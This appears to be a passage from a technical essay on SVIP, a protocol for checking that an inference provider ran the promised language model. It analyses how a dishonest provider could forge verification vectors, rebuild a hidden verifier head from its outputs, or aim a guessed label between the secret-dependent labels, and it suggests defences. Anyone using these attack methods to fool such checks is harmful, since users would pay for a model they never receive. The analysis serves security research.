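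The theorem requires a threshold between the two pass rates, $p_0<\tau<p_1$.

Both bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality. The average of $B$ independent results, each between 0 and 1, has at most an $e^{-2Bt^2}$ chance of missing its expected value by $t$ or more in a given direction. For an honest provider, $t$ is $p_1$ minus the threshold.

For Llama-3.1-70B, $p_1$ is 96.87%. With 30 requests and a threshold of one half, an honest provider fails only if it passes 14 checks or fewer. The chance of this depends heavily on the method of calculation:

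| Method | Chance of rejecting an honest provider |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | $1.7\times10^{-49}$ |
| Exact binomial sum | $8\times10^{-17}$ |
| Hoeffding bound | $2\times10^{-6}$ |

The normal approximation is too small by a factor of more than $10^{32}$, because 14 passes is almost 16 standard deviations below an honest provider's average of about 29. The Hoeffding bound is very loose, but it is guaranteed to hold, and even two in a million is small enough for an honest provider.

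The trouble lies in $p_0$. For a provider that runs Llama-2-7B and makes no attempt to forge, $p_0$ is 0.81%, and the theorem works as intended. For a forger who passes 99.9% of the time, $p_0$ is larger than $p_1$, so no threshold satisfies $p_0<\tau<p_1$. With 30 requests and a threshold of one half, the chance of catching this forger is about $10^{-40}$. The forger would pass all 30 checks 97% of the time, whereas an honest provider would do so only 39% of the time. (The two pass rates come from different versions of the protocol, so the comparison is only an illustration.)

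A user could try to catch forgers by distrusting providers who pass too often. With 200 requests, flagging providers with at most one failure would misjudge fewer than 2% of honest providers and fewer than 2% of forgers. But a forger can match an honest provider's pass rate by deliberately sending a bad vector in about 3% of requests.

Aggregation also has a weakness unrelated to forging. A provider that ran Llama-2-7B on four requests in ten would pass about 58% of its checks, so it would usually pass a threshold of one half. For providers that switch models now and then, Sun, Li and colleagues suggest the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating which requests the specified model handled and re-estimating the pass rates. If the requests are independent, however, the results give only one overall pass rate, which is not enough to determine $p_1$, $p_0$ and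 the share of switched requests. The platform would have to supply $p_1$ and $p_0$ from its own tests. Once forged vectors pass as often as honest ones, the overall rate no longer depends on how many requests the provider switched.

### Hiding the head

A provider needs the head to compute the gradient, and in SVIP it can get the head by registering as a user. The head runs on users' machines, where it and the network that computes labels together take up 1,428 MB of graphics memory.

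It is also hard to keep users from extracting a network from software they run themselves. Apple's NeuralHash, announced in 2021, was meant to recognise known images of child sexual abuse on people's devices. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted its neural network and table of weights from a Mac in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021).

The platform could instead keep the head on its own servers and tell users the result of each check. It would then have to take part in every transaction, which SVIP tries to avoid. The answers could also reveal the head. Yao (2026) found this in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* with verifiers that judge an image's origin, such as a camera or a particular AI image generator, from its pixels. The study's main verifiers pass the image through CLIP, a public image network, and then through a head whose weights the attacker does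 not know.

For an image $x$, CLIP produces a list of features $\phi(x)$, and a linear head turns them into a probability $P_j(x)$ for each possible origin $j$. Comparing each probability with that of a reference origin $m$ gives

$$\ln\frac{P_j(x)}{P_m(x)} = w_j\cdot\phi(x),$$

where $w_j$ stands for the unknown weights and those of the reference origin are set to zero. If the service publishes its probabilities, the attacker knows everything in this equation except $w_j$. Each query therefore yields one linear equation for each set of weights. With as many queries as there are features, and independent features, the attacker can solve for the whole head.

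Yao tested this on a verifier with three possible origins: real photographs and two versions of the generator Stable Diffusion. After 2,048 queries, the reconstructed head's scores were off by about $7\times10^{-8}$. Yao then used gradients through the reconstruction to edit images until the original verifier assigned them a chosen false origin. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 and succeeded 100% of the time.

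The reconstruction doesn't need to be this accurate. Yao proves that if its scores are within $\varepsilon$ of the real ones on every image the attacker could submit, using it lowers the attacker's final score by at most $2\varepsilon$, plus whatever the search misses. The bound is $2\varepsilon$ because the reconstruction could undervalue the best image by up to $\varepsilon$ and overvalue the image the attacker chose by up to $\varepsilon$.

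Revealing less helped only in some cases. In a further test with five origins and the same limit on edits, the success rates were:

| What the service reveals | Linear head | Two-layer head | Ready-made detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One score | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| The most likely origin | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Accept or reject | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Accept, reject or no decision | 0% | 0% | 9% |

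Declining to decide in doubtful cases was the only defence that worked on all three. Yao cautions that a low measured attack success rate does not prove a verifier robust. Retraining the three-origin verifier raised its accuracy from 51.7% to 86.9%, but the attacks still succeeded every time.

Yao's experiments covered small pixel edits on local copies of the verifiers, mostly built on CLIP. Against a verifier built on a different network, ResNet-18, attacks designed with CLIP features made 38% of AI images pass as real and no real images pass as AI. An attacker with the wrong features loses much of the advantage. A provider in SVIP avoids this problem because it submits the head's input directly. It can also choose the most convenient vectors as queries, and it has no original image to preserve. But a three-layer head does not reduce to linear equations, so the provider would have to train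 its own copy, an attack that Sun, Li and colleagues did not test.

### Related attacks

Many attacks use gradients to find an input that produces a chosen output. An adversarial example is a real input changed slightly so that a network gives the wrong answer. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes to images that online platforms try to recognise when someone uploads them again. Eight learned recognition systems failed on 98.6% of the altered images on average. A defence that strengthens the original image and takes a vote over many noisy comparisons reduced this to 11.8%. It also guarantees that changes below a certain size cannot break a match. This guarantee is useful because the altered image must still look like the original, but a forged vector doesn't have to resemble anything, so a guarantee that covers only small changes would not constrain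 it.

Fooling images are a closer comparison, since they need not resemble any real object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used gradients and simulated evolution to produce images that meant nothing to people but that classifiers labelled with 99.99% confidence. One network classified white noise as a lion. A person looking at that image would notice the problem at once, but the returned vector is a list of numbers with no meaning to a human reader, and in the simple protocol only the head checks it.

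In model inversion, the attacker tries to recover information about hidden data. Struppek and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network learned to reconstruct images from their perceptual hashes, which are short codes that similar images share. That attack succeeds only if the result resembles the original image. A forger needs only a vector that the verifier accepts, whether or not it resembles the honest one.

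Finding a vector for a given label also resembles finding a preimage of a cryptographic hash, an input that produces a given code, which is meant to be infeasible. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, puts the strength of the widely used SHA-256 against this attack at 256 bits, or about $2^{256}$ attempts. Cryptographers design these functions so that a small change to the input scrambles the output, and an attacker can't tell whether a wrong guess was close. Training, by contrast, needs a head whose output changes smoothly, so that the gradient shows how to improve.

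NeuralHash uses a learned network in place of a cryptographic hash. It turns an image into 128 numbers, then computes 96 bits, each of which depends on whether a weighted sum of those numbers is positive. Struppek and colleagues altered 10,000 images, aiming each at the closest hash in a database of dog pictures. They matched all 96 bits in 90.81% of cases, after 1,190 steps on average, even though they had to work back through a network with 1.8 million parameters and keep each picture looking much the same. The weighted sums form a linear head with fewer outputs than inputs. If its 96 rows are independent, anyone able to submit the 128 numbers directly could produce any hash by solving linear equations.

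The fine-tuning and adapter attacks described earlier have the same aim as direct vector optimisation, but in those attacks the provider trains a network once and reuses it. After training, the provider needs neither the head nor the label to make a forgery, although without them it can't check the result before sending it.

Fine-tuning suits few pairs of models. The six substitutes in the SVIP experiments have hidden states of 1,600 to 4,096 entries, while the five specified models have 5,120 to 8,192, so none of the substitutes fits without an adapter. Falcon-40B and Llama-3.1-70B both have 8,192, so a provider could fine-tune Falcon-40B to pass as Llama-3.1-70B, but the provider would save much less than with a 7-billion-parameter model. Changing the last layer's hidden states would also change the text, because the model predicts its next token from them, so the provider might need a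 second, unmodified copy to write the answers.

An adapter avoids both problems because it changes the width of the hidden states without changing the substitute's text. If the adapter's vector failed on an unfamiliar prompt, a provider that still had the head and the label could repair it with a few steps of direct optimisation, starting from that vector instead of random numbers.

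## Labels that depend on a secret

The full SVIP protocol still lets the provider send any vector and still assumes that the provider may have the head, but it hides the label. The platform gives each user a secret $s$, a string of bits that it never shows the provider, and the label $y(x,s)$ now depends on both the prompt $x$ and the secret. A forger can still calculate how each entry of a vector changes the head's output, but it doesn't know which output the user expects.

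Suppose the secret were a single bit and the label a pair of numbers. For some prompt, the label is $(1,0)$ if the bit is 0 and $(0,1)$ if it is 1, and the user accepts any prediction within 0.5 of the label. Gradient descent can find a vector for either label, but the forger doesn't know the bit and will choose the wrong label half the time. The prediction with the smallest average squared distance from the two labels is $(0.5, 0.5)$, but it always fails because it is 0.71 from each. SVIP's secrets have 48 bits, so there are about $2.8\times10^{14}$ possible secrets.

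### One request, step by step

The platform trains four small networks. Two are the feature extractor $g$ and the head $f$, as before. The labelling network computes $y(x,s)$, and the embedding network turns a secret into a vector called the task token, $t(s)$. A request then runs as follows:

1. The platform picks a random secret. It sends the secret to the user and the task token to the provider.
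2. The user sends the prompt $x$ to the provider.
3. The provider runs the specified model, which yields the text and the hidden states $h(x)$. It joins the task token to the table of hidden states as an extra row and applies the feature extractor to the enlarged table.
4. The provider sends back the text and the returned vector, $z = g(t(s)\oplus h(x))$, where $\oplus$ stands for the joining.
5. The user computes the prediction $f(z)$ and the label $y(x,s)$, and accepts if the two are close enough.

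The platform doesn't repeat the first step for every prompt. One secret serves several hundred prompts before the platform replaces it.

| | Platform | User | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret $s$ | yes | yes | no |
| Embedding network | yes | no | no |
| Task token $t(s)$ | yes | no | yes |
| Prompt $x$ | no | yes | yes |
| Hidden states $h(x)$ | no | no | yes |
| Feature extractor $g$ | yes | no | yes |
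| Returned vector $z$ | no | yes | yes |
| Head $f$ and labelling network | yes | yes | only through a user account |

A provider that opens a user account gets the head, the labelling network and a secret for that account. That secret gives the wrong labels for other users' prompts, so to forge a vector for another user by direct optimisation, the provider still needs that user's 48-bit secret or some other way to learn the label.

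### Why the provider needs the task token

Without the token, an honest provider would return $g(h(x))$, which is the same vector for every secret. The head would turn it into a single prediction, while the correct label would change with the secret. Write $\eta$ for the largest distance the user tolerates between prediction and label. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|y(x,s)-y(x,s')\| \;\le\; \|y(x,s)-f(z)\| + \|f(z)-y(x,s')\|.$$

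If the vector passed under both secrets, the right-hand side would be at most $2\eta$. So when two labels are more than $2\eta$ apart, no vector can pass for both, and an honest provider without the token would have to guess, as the forger does.

The platform could instead feed the secret into the head, since the user holds both. The honest provider would then need no token, but the design would let the forger back in. One honest vector would have to pass under nearly every secret, so such all-purpose vectors would exist, and the forger could search for one. It would make up $N$ secrets, compute their labels with the labelling network from its user account, and minimise the average loss:

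$$\min_{z}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(z,s_i),\,y(x,s_i)\big).$$

The task token prevents this because each secret now requires a different vector.

Sun, Li and colleagues took the idea from prefix tuning, which adapts a language model to a new task by training a few extra vectors placed before its input while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. In SVIP, the task is to predict the labels for one secret. The added token is as wide as a hidden state, so for Llama-3.1-70B the feature extractor receives 49 rows of 8,192 numbers instead of 48.

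The token must carry information about the secret, because otherwise the honest provider's vector could not lead to the right label. The protocol therefore relies on the provider being unable to recover the secret from the token, and the platform retrains the networks after a set number of secrets to limit that risk. A provider can also learn an approximate label by running the specified model and putting the honest vector through the head, but by then it has already done the work it was paid to do for that prompt.

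### Distinguishability

The labels have to change enough with the secret for any of this to work. Sun, Li and colleagues call the property secret distinguishability. For the same prompt and two different secrets,

$$P\big(y(x,s)\neq y(x,s')\big)\ge\delta,$$

with $\delta$ close to 1. When labels are lists of continuous numbers, two of them almost always differ slightly, so the condition becomes

$$P\big(\|y(x,s)-y(x,s')\|_2\ge \eta\big)\ge\delta.$$

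The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for straight-line distance. In the trained system, the estimate of $\delta$ exceeds 99% for all five specified models. The condition is slightly weaker than the one from the triangle inequality. For example, two labels $1.5\eta$ apart count as distinct, but a prediction halfway between them is within $0.75\eta$ of each and passes under both secrets.

Set-of-words labels cannot have this property because they depend only on the prompt. Every secret gives the same label, so the probability is zero.

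A simple rule can make the labels depend on a secret. For example, the user could hold a 100-bit secret and flip each entry of the label where the secret has a 1. Two different secrets then always give different labels, and $\delta$ is exactly 1. But a provider could run the specified model honestly on one prompt, read the label from the head, and compare it with the public set-of-words label. The flipped entries would reveal the whole secret, and the provider could forge vectors for every later prompt until the secret changed. Distinguishability is necessary, but it doesn't measure how much one label reveals about the next.

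### Training the labelling network

SVIP computes its labels with a trained network. A ready-made sentence embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns the prompt into a vector that reflects its meaning, and a two-layer network turns the secret into another vector. A three-layer network takes both vectors and outputs the label, a list of 128 numbers.

The platform trains this network with a contrastive loss, which rewards distance between labels for the same prompt under different secrets:

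$$\min_\gamma\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,s,s'}\big[\|y_\gamma(x,s)-y_\gamma(x,s')\|_2\big],$$

where $\gamma$ stands for the network's weights. The minus sign turns the minimisation into a search for large distances.

On its own, this loss has a bad solution. The network could ignore the prompt and give each secret one fixed label far from all the others. A provider could then reuse one stored vector for every later answer under that secret, which labels were meant to prevent. Sun, Li and colleagues therefore add a second term:

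$$\min_\gamma\; -w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|y_\gamma(x,s)-y_\gamma(x,s')\|_2\big] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\,\|y_\gamma(x,s)-y_\gamma(x',s)\|_2-\|u(x)-u(x')\|_2\,\big|\Big].$$

Here $u(x)$ is the sentence embedding of the prompt, and the weight $w$ is 0.5. The new term compares two prompts under the same secret and pushes their labels to be as far apart as their embeddings. If the embeddings are 1.0 apart and the labels only 0.2 apart, the penalty before weighting is 0.8. Prompts with different meanings thus get different labels, while close paraphrases may get similar ones.

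The combined loss still leaves a gap. Suppose the network learned to add a part that depends only on the prompt to a part that depends only on the secret:

$$y(x,s)=a(x)+b(s).$$

The prompt's part cancels out of the first term and the secret's part cancels out of the second, so a network of this form could do very well on both. It would also have the weakness of the flipped set-of-words label. After one honest run, the provider would know roughly $y(x,s)$, and it could find the label of any other prompt from

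$$y(x',s)=y(x,s)+a(x')-a(x).$$

It could compute the difference $a(x')-a(x)$ using the labelling network and any secret of its own. The trained network may well mix prompt and secret more thoroughly than this, but the loss doesn't require it to, and Sun, Li and colleagues don't report testing whether it does.

The labelling network was trained for six passes over 100,000 prompts, each with eight secrets. It never receives hidden states, so the platform can use the same network for several specified models.

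### Training the verifier

With the labels fixed, the platform trains the other three networks together. The objective is the one from the simple protocol with the secret added in two places:

$$\phi^*,\theta^*,\psi^*=\arg\min_{\phi,\theta,\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\Big[\ell\big(f_\phi(g_\theta(t_\psi(s)\oplus h_{\text{spec}}(x))),\;y_{\gamma^*}(x,s)\big)\Big].$$

The weights $\psi$ belong to the embedding network, and $\gamma^*$ denotes the finished labelling network, which stays fixed. The embedding network has to produce tokens that specify the target labels for the feature extractor, which has to combine that information with the prompt's hidden states.

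The feature extractor is a transformer with four layers, twice as many as in the version that Sun, Li and colleagues attacked. The head has three layers and the embedding network has four. The networks were trained for eight passes on 150,000 prompts with four secrets each. That makes at most 600,000 different secrets, or about one in 470 million of those possible, so the secret in use is nearly always one that was absent from training.

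### From exact match to distance threshold

An honest provider can match 100 rounded bits, but it cannot hit 128 continuous numbers exactly. Even a perfectly trained head would not solve this. *DiFR* points out that running the same inference twice often gives different results because of harmless numerical noise. The user therefore accepts any prediction within the threshold distance of the label:

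$$V(x,z)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \|f(z)-y(x,s)\|_2\le\eta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To set $\eta$, the platform runs the specified model honestly on a set of validation prompts, measures the distance for each, and takes the 95th percentile. With 1,000 distances sorted from smallest to largest, that is roughly the 950th. About 5% of honest vectors therefore fail by design.

The platform chooses the threshold according to how many honest providers it is willing to fail. This choice doesn't use substitute models, so the platform then has to measure how many dishonest providers get through. A larger $\eta$ would fail fewer honest vectors, but it would also accept more vectors from substitutes and make labels for different secrets harder to tell apart.

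### Accuracy

Sun, Li and colleagues trained and tested SVIP on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They kept the English conversations and split the users' prompts into sentences. The five specified models have between 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the six substitutes have between 1.5 and 7 billion. They tested each pairing on 10,000 new prompts with 30 random secrets per prompt, or 300,000 checks per pairing.

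False rejection ranged from 3.02% for Falcon-40B to 4.41% for Llama-2-13B, and averaged 3.49%. False acceptance was highest, at 2.44%, when Vicuna-7B replaced Llama-2-13B. It was 0.00% for GPT-NeoX-20B with all six substitutes.

A smaller model from the same family as the specified model passed checks about as often as an unrelated model did. With Llama-2-13B as the specified model, Llama-2-7B passed 2.04% of checks, the unrelated OPT-6.7B passed 2.03%, and random numbers in place of hidden states passed 1.97%.

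The test setup may explain part of this. The random matrix that widens every substitute's hidden states has entries from a standard normal distribution. This multiplies each vector's norm by about 72 to 91, depending on the specified model, and the description mentions no rescaling. The feature extractor therefore received input unlike anything in its training, whichever substitute produced it. None of the six substitutes is a quantised copy of the specified model, which would need no such matrix and would be much harder to catch.

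### Unfamiliar prompts

The error rates rise on other kinds of prompts. Sun, Li and colleagues kept the networks and thresholds from LMSYS-Chat-1M and tested them on two other collections. ToxicChat contains hostile prompts, including attempts to get a model to break its rules. web_questions contains short factual questions, such as which country Grand Bahama is in. The table gives the false rejection rates, then the highest false acceptance rate among the six substitutes.

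| Specified model | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ToxicChat | web_questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 4.41% / 2.44% | 3.40% / 5.12% | 6.80% / 3.27% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.47% / 0.00% | 15.35% / 0.00% | 5.72% / 0.00% |
| OPT-30B | 3.42% / 0.83% | 2.56% / 0.18% | 6.37% / 0.24% |
| Falcon-40B | 3.02% / 0.01% | 10.30% / 0.00% | 15.98% / 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.13% / 2.07% | 9.24% / 6.47% | 13.18% / 4.25% |

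Sun, Li and colleagues describe the increase in false rejections as slight and acceptable. That understates the increase for Falcon-40B, whose false rejection rate on web_questions rose to five times its original value. They point out that 30 requests still separate honest from dishonest providers almost perfectly, which is right if the threshold is one half. An honest Falcon-40B provider that passes 84% of its checks would pass fewer than half of 30 about three times in a million.

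A user needs a stricter threshold to catch a provider that cheats only some of the time, but the pass rate then also depends on the questions. An honest Falcon-40B provider passes 97% of checks on ordinary chat and 84% on web_questions. A provider that answered ordinary chat but used a substitute for 13% of requests would also pass 84%. The user couldn't tell from the pass rate alone whether a provider was dishonest or had received an unusual set of questions.

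The platform could probably raise the threshold for Falcon-40B and GPT-NeoX-20B, since they accept almost no substitutes. For Llama-3.1-70B, both error rates went up on both collections, and moving the threshold would lower one only by raising the other.

Training on the right kind of prompt seems to be the better remedy. Sun, Li and colleagues also trained and tested the protocol on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a set of programming problems, using OPT-30B and Llama-3.1-70B as specified models. The false rejection rate was between 1.03% and 2.28%, and the false acceptance rate was at most 1.40%. But a platform can't always know what its users will ask, and these tests don't show how well one verifier would handle a mixture of prompt types.

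### What it costs to run

The provider's extra work takes 0.0017 to 0.0019 seconds per prompt and uses 980 MB of graphics memory. The user's work takes 0.0056 or 0.0057 seconds. This time hardly changes with the size of the specified model because the user never handles hidden states. These timings come from an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre processor, so a home computer would be slower.

Retraining the feature extractor, head and embedding network takes from 75 minutes for Llama-2-13B to 85 minutes for Llama-3.1-70B on one such processor. The platform can reuse the hidden states it stored the first time.

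Cryptographic proofs take far longer. The 800-second proof mentioned earlier comes from zkLLM, and checking it takes another 3.95 seconds. Proof systems are getting faster, particularly when many machines share the work. In *NanoZK*, for example, Wang (2026) proves each layer of a model separately so that processors can work in parallel. Wang projects that a proof for GPT-2-Small, which has only 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes on one graphics processor or two minutes on twelve, and treats live conversation as outside the system's scope.

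The extra overhead gives a much stronger assurance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Wang puts the chance that a false proof passes at about $3\times10^{-37}$ for a 32-layer model, even if the provider is actively trying to cheat. SVIP's false acceptance rates apply only to the substitutes and tests used to measure them, and Sun, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol offers no strict security guarantee.

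*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also objects that SVIP needs separate training for each model, regular replacement of secrets, and an intermediary. The training seems a minor burden, at 85 minutes per model. The intermediary is harder to remove, because users who made their own task tokens would need access to the embedding network, and any provider with a user account would then have it too. That provider could generate any number of secret-token pairs and study how to get from one to the other. Users also have to trust the platform not to pass their secrets to a provider. Sun, Li and colleagues leave a version without a third party to future work.

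### The attacks the secret blocks

Sun, Li and colleagues say the secret stops direct vector optimisation, as well as the fine-tuning and adapter attacks that train towards the label. All of these attacks minimise a loss that contains the true label, which the provider can no longer compute.

The argument is sound for direct vector optimisation as long as the label stays hidden, but it rests on the protocol's design. The 99.90% success rate is for the simple protocol, and Sun, Li and colleagues report no comparable figure for a forger who attacks the full protocol with guessed or estimated labels.

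The argument is less convincing for the adapter, which needs labels only during training. A provider with user accounts has the labels for its own secrets, so it could train the adapter on many of them and then use it with other users' task tokens. This would work only if the adapter generalises well enough to new secrets. The honest networks do generalise to new secrets, so we can't assume the adapter would fail.

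A provider can also try to work out the label by guessing the secret or recovering it from the task token. If it succeeds, it can compute $y(x,s)$ for every prompt under that secret, and direct vector optimisation works again as it did in the simple protocol.

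## How well a hidden label resists guessing

A provider that cannot compute the label can still guess it. It makes up a secret $s'$, runs the labelling network from its user account, and searches for a vector that produces $y(x,s')$. The vector passes if the true label $y(x,s)$ is within $\eta$ of the guess.

Sun, Li and colleagues estimated how often a provider could pass by guessing a secret and optimising towards its label. For each test prompt from LMSYS-Chat-1M, they drew 30 pairs of secrets and computed the distance between the two labels in each pair. They estimated $\delta$ as the share of distances that were at least $\eta$, which ranged from 99.47% for Llama-2-13B to 99.87% for Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that the provider would pass $1-0.9947=0.53\%$ of the time in the worst case.

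This success rate is far higher than the chance of guessing a 48-bit secret. The provider only needs a secret whose label is close to the right one, and for a typical prompt about 1.5 trillion of the 280 trillion secrets qualify. A rate of 0.53% is equivalent to the chance of guessing a secret of fewer than eight bits. A longer secret would not change this rate, because it depends on how widely the labels spread compared with $\eta$. The labelling network doesn't depend on the specified model, so the five estimates presumably differ because of the five values of $\eta$.

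The estimate also averages over prompts and secrets together, although the platform uses each secret for several hundred prompts. The training loss allows the label to be a sum of a prompt part and a secret part, $a(x)+b(s)$. In that case, the distance between the labels for two secrets would be the same for every prompt, so a guessed secret would pass on all of them or none. About one guess in 190 would let a provider pass every check until the platform changed the secret. The bounds on batches of requests would not cover this case because they assume independent results.

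### Aiming between the labels

Guessing a secret is only one way to choose a target. The provider does better to aim for the point that has the most labels within $\eta$ of it, whether or not any secret produces that point. For a prompt $x$, the best possible success rate is

$$q(x)=\max_{c}\;P_s\big(\|c-y(x,s)\|_2\le\eta\big),$$

where $c$ is the chosen prediction and the probability runs over the secrets the platform might have picked.

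In the earlier example with a one-bit secret, the midpoint between the two labels failed because it lies 0.71 from each and the tolerance was 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.8, the midpoint would always pass. The labels would still be 1.41 apart, so they would count as distinct and $\delta$ would be exactly 1.

The same thing can happen with trillions of labels. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the labels are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $R$ in a space with many dimensions. The squared distance between two of them is

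$$\|y-y'\|^2 = 2R^2-2\,y\cdot y'.$$

Two random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so the product $y\cdot y'$ is close to zero and the labels are about $\sqrt2R\approx1.41R$ apart. With 128 entries, as in SVIP, the standard deviation of that distance is only about $0.06R$. The centre of the sphere is exactly $R$ from every label. If $\eta$ lies between $R$ and roughly $1.25R$, the centre therefore matches every label, even though almost no two labels match each other.

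| Tolerance $\eta$ | Guessing a secret passes | Best single prediction passes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8R$ | less than $10^{-12}$ | less than $10^{-12}$ |
| $0.95R$ | about $10^{-11}$ | 0.016% |
| $R$ | about $10^{-9}$ | 100% |
| $1.245R$ | 0.52% | 100% |

The last row has almost the same $\delta$ as Llama-2-13B. A platform could therefore measure a distinguishability of 99.5% for a labelling network that gives no protection. The training loss does not prevent this, because it rewards distance between pairs of labels, and a crowded centre does not reduce that distance.

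A provider could look for the best prediction with the tools it already has. It would make up $N$ secrets, compute their labels for the prompt, and search for

$$\max_z\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma\!\left(\frac{\eta-\|f(z)-y(x,s_i)\|_2}{T}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $T$ is a small positive number. Each term is close to 1 when the prediction is within $\eta$ of that label and close to 0 when it is well outside. A plain count of matches would have no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a label crosses the boundary. Before sending anything, the provider could test the optimised vector on new made-up secrets to estimate how often it would pass.

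### What the distances between labels can settle

The sphere is a hypothetical case, and SVIP's labels may be quite different. The counterexample and the following bound are not from the SVIP paper, but both use only its definitions.

Take two independent random secrets and the best prediction $c$. Each label lies within $\eta$ of $c$ with probability $q$, so both do with probability $q^2$. Whenever both do, the triangle inequality puts the two labels within $2\eta$ of each other. Hence

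$$q^2\;\le\;P\big(\|y(x,s)-y(x,s')\|_2\le2\eta\big).$$

There is also a bound from below. A randomly guessed label is one of the points the provider may choose, and the best point does at least as well as a random one. Leaving out $x$ and writing $D$ for the distance between two labels for the same prompt,

$$P(D\le\eta)\;\le\;q\;\le\;\sqrt{P(D\le2\eta)}.$$

Both inequalities also hold after averaging over prompts, provided the average is taken inside the square root. For Llama-2-13B the left-hand side is about 0.53%. This is a lower bound on the best guess's success rate, but Sun, Li and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

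The limit on a guess's pass rate depends on how many pairs of labels lie within twice the tolerance, $2\eta$, of each other. If 1% of pairs were that close, the best guess could pass at most 10% of the time. To guarantee a pass rate below 1%, fewer than one pair in 10,000 can be that close. The existing experiment covers about 300,000 pairs, which is enough to check whether the labels meet this condition.

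Sun, Li and colleagues have plotted the distances between labels for the same prompt under different secrets, with Llama-2-13B's threshold marked. This distribution would show how well a hidden label resists guessing. They state the share of pairs below $\eta$, but not below $2\eta$. If almost no pairs fall below $2\eta$, no single prediction can do well, and the argument for the secret holds against blind guessing.

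The same distribution could expose a weakness. For any set of labels, the mean squared distance from the average label is exactly half the mean squared distance between two random labels. Call the latter $m$. A provider that simply aims at the average label then passes at least

$$1-\frac{m}{2\eta^2}$$

of the time, by Markov's inequality. If labels were typically $1.2\eta$ apart, this would come to at least 28%, even though nearly every pair counted as distinct.

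The distances may not settle how often the best guess passes. On the sphere with $\eta=0.8R$, nearly all pairs lie within $2\eta$, so the ceiling is close to 100%, yet the best guess passes less than once in a trillion attempts. A platform in that position would have to run the search for the best guess itself. The SVIP paper reports no optimised best-guess attack on the protected protocol. This leaves a gap in the argument that the secret stops direct vector optimisation, but neither the paper nor this reasoning shows that the attack succeeds.

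A user who checks many requests can tolerate a moderate guessing rate if the threshold is high enough. Suppose the best guess had a 40% chance of passing each check, independently of the others. If the user checked 30 requests and required at least half to pass, a provider that guessed would be accepted about 18% of the time. Raising the threshold to 70% would cut that to about 0.1%, and honest providers, who pass roughly 96% of checks, would still hardly ever fail. The rate $p_0$ in the batch calculation should therefore be the best guess's pass rate, which may be much higher than a substitute model's.

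### The same problem in biometrics

People who study fingerprint and face recognition have a name for an input that matches many people. Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, call it a wolf. Their attacker knows every algorithm in the system but has no sample from the person it wants to impersonate, much as an SVIP provider knows the networks but not the user's secret. The wolf attack probability is the success rate of the best single input $w$ against a randomly chosen user $v$:

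$$\mathrm{WAP}=\max_w\;\operatorname{Ave}_{v}\;P\big(w \text{ matches } v\big).$$

An attacker's input may be artificial. An input that matches everyone is called a universal wolf, and the centre of the sphere is an example. Inuma and colleagues object to the usual practice of judging security by the false acceptance rate. That rate is based on the assumption that an impostor presents their own finger or face, and it can be far below the wolf attack probability.

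Real systems have wolves, which are inputs that match many people's templates. A small fingerprint sensor records only part of a finger, so a system may store more than ten partial prints of each finger and accept a match with any of them. *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) describes a search for partial prints that matched at least 4% of other people. The five best prints together matched 26.46% of users in one collection and 65.2% in another. Attackers can also create wolves. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) used an image generator to search for faces that would match many people's templates. Those attackers wanted a sample that looked like a real face, but someone forging returned vectors doesn't have that constraint.

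Cryptographers measure the same quantity in bits. Fuller, Reyzin and Smith, in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, study ways of turning a noisy reading, such as an iris scan, into a stable key. Anyone who guesses a value within the permitted distance $t$ of the original reading $W$ gets the key too. Their measure of how hard this is, fuzzy min-entropy, is

$$H^{\text{fuzz}}_{t,\infty}(W)=-\log_2\max_{w'}P\big(W\in B_t(w')\big),$$

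where $B_t(w')$ is the ball of radius $t$ around the guess $w'$. With labels in place of readings and $\eta$ in place of $t$, the probability in the formula is $q$. They prove that the key can never be longer than the fuzzy min-entropy.

Their example of iris scans shows why the distances matter. An iris code has 2,048 bits, and researchers estimate its entropy at about 249 bits. A system that tolerates 205 wrong bits accepts about $2^{1024}$ codes around each original. The traditional estimate subtracts 1,024 from 249, and the negative result offers no assurance. But the closest observed pair of different irises differed in 548 bits. Two codes within 205 bits of the same guess can differ in at most 410 bits, so no guess could have matched both irises of any observed pair. SVIP lacks a comparable measurement at twice its tolerance.

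Fuller and colleagues also warn that attackers may know the distribution better than the designer does. In SVIP, both the platform and a provider with a user account can generate as many labels as they like, so neither has to estimate the distribution from scarce data.

Inuma and colleagues propose a remedy that SVIP could borrow. Their verifier sets a separate tolerance for each input, just small enough that the input matches less than a chosen share of users, so an input close to everybody gets a very strict tolerance. They prove that no wolf can then match more than that share of users, if the verifier knows the distribution of distances exactly.

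An SVIP user could do something similar by ranking. The user would make up 999 other secrets, compute their labels for the prompt, and check that the true label is both among the ten closest to the prediction and within $\eta$ of it. If the returned vector carries no information about the secret, the true label is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the provider passes at most 1% of the time, even if it aims at the centre. Honest predictions should usually pass if they lie much closer to their own label than to the others. The user would have to run the labelling network 1,000 times per prompt, but would need only one sentence embedding. SVIP does not include this check, and the guarantee would fail if the provider learned something about the secret from the task token.

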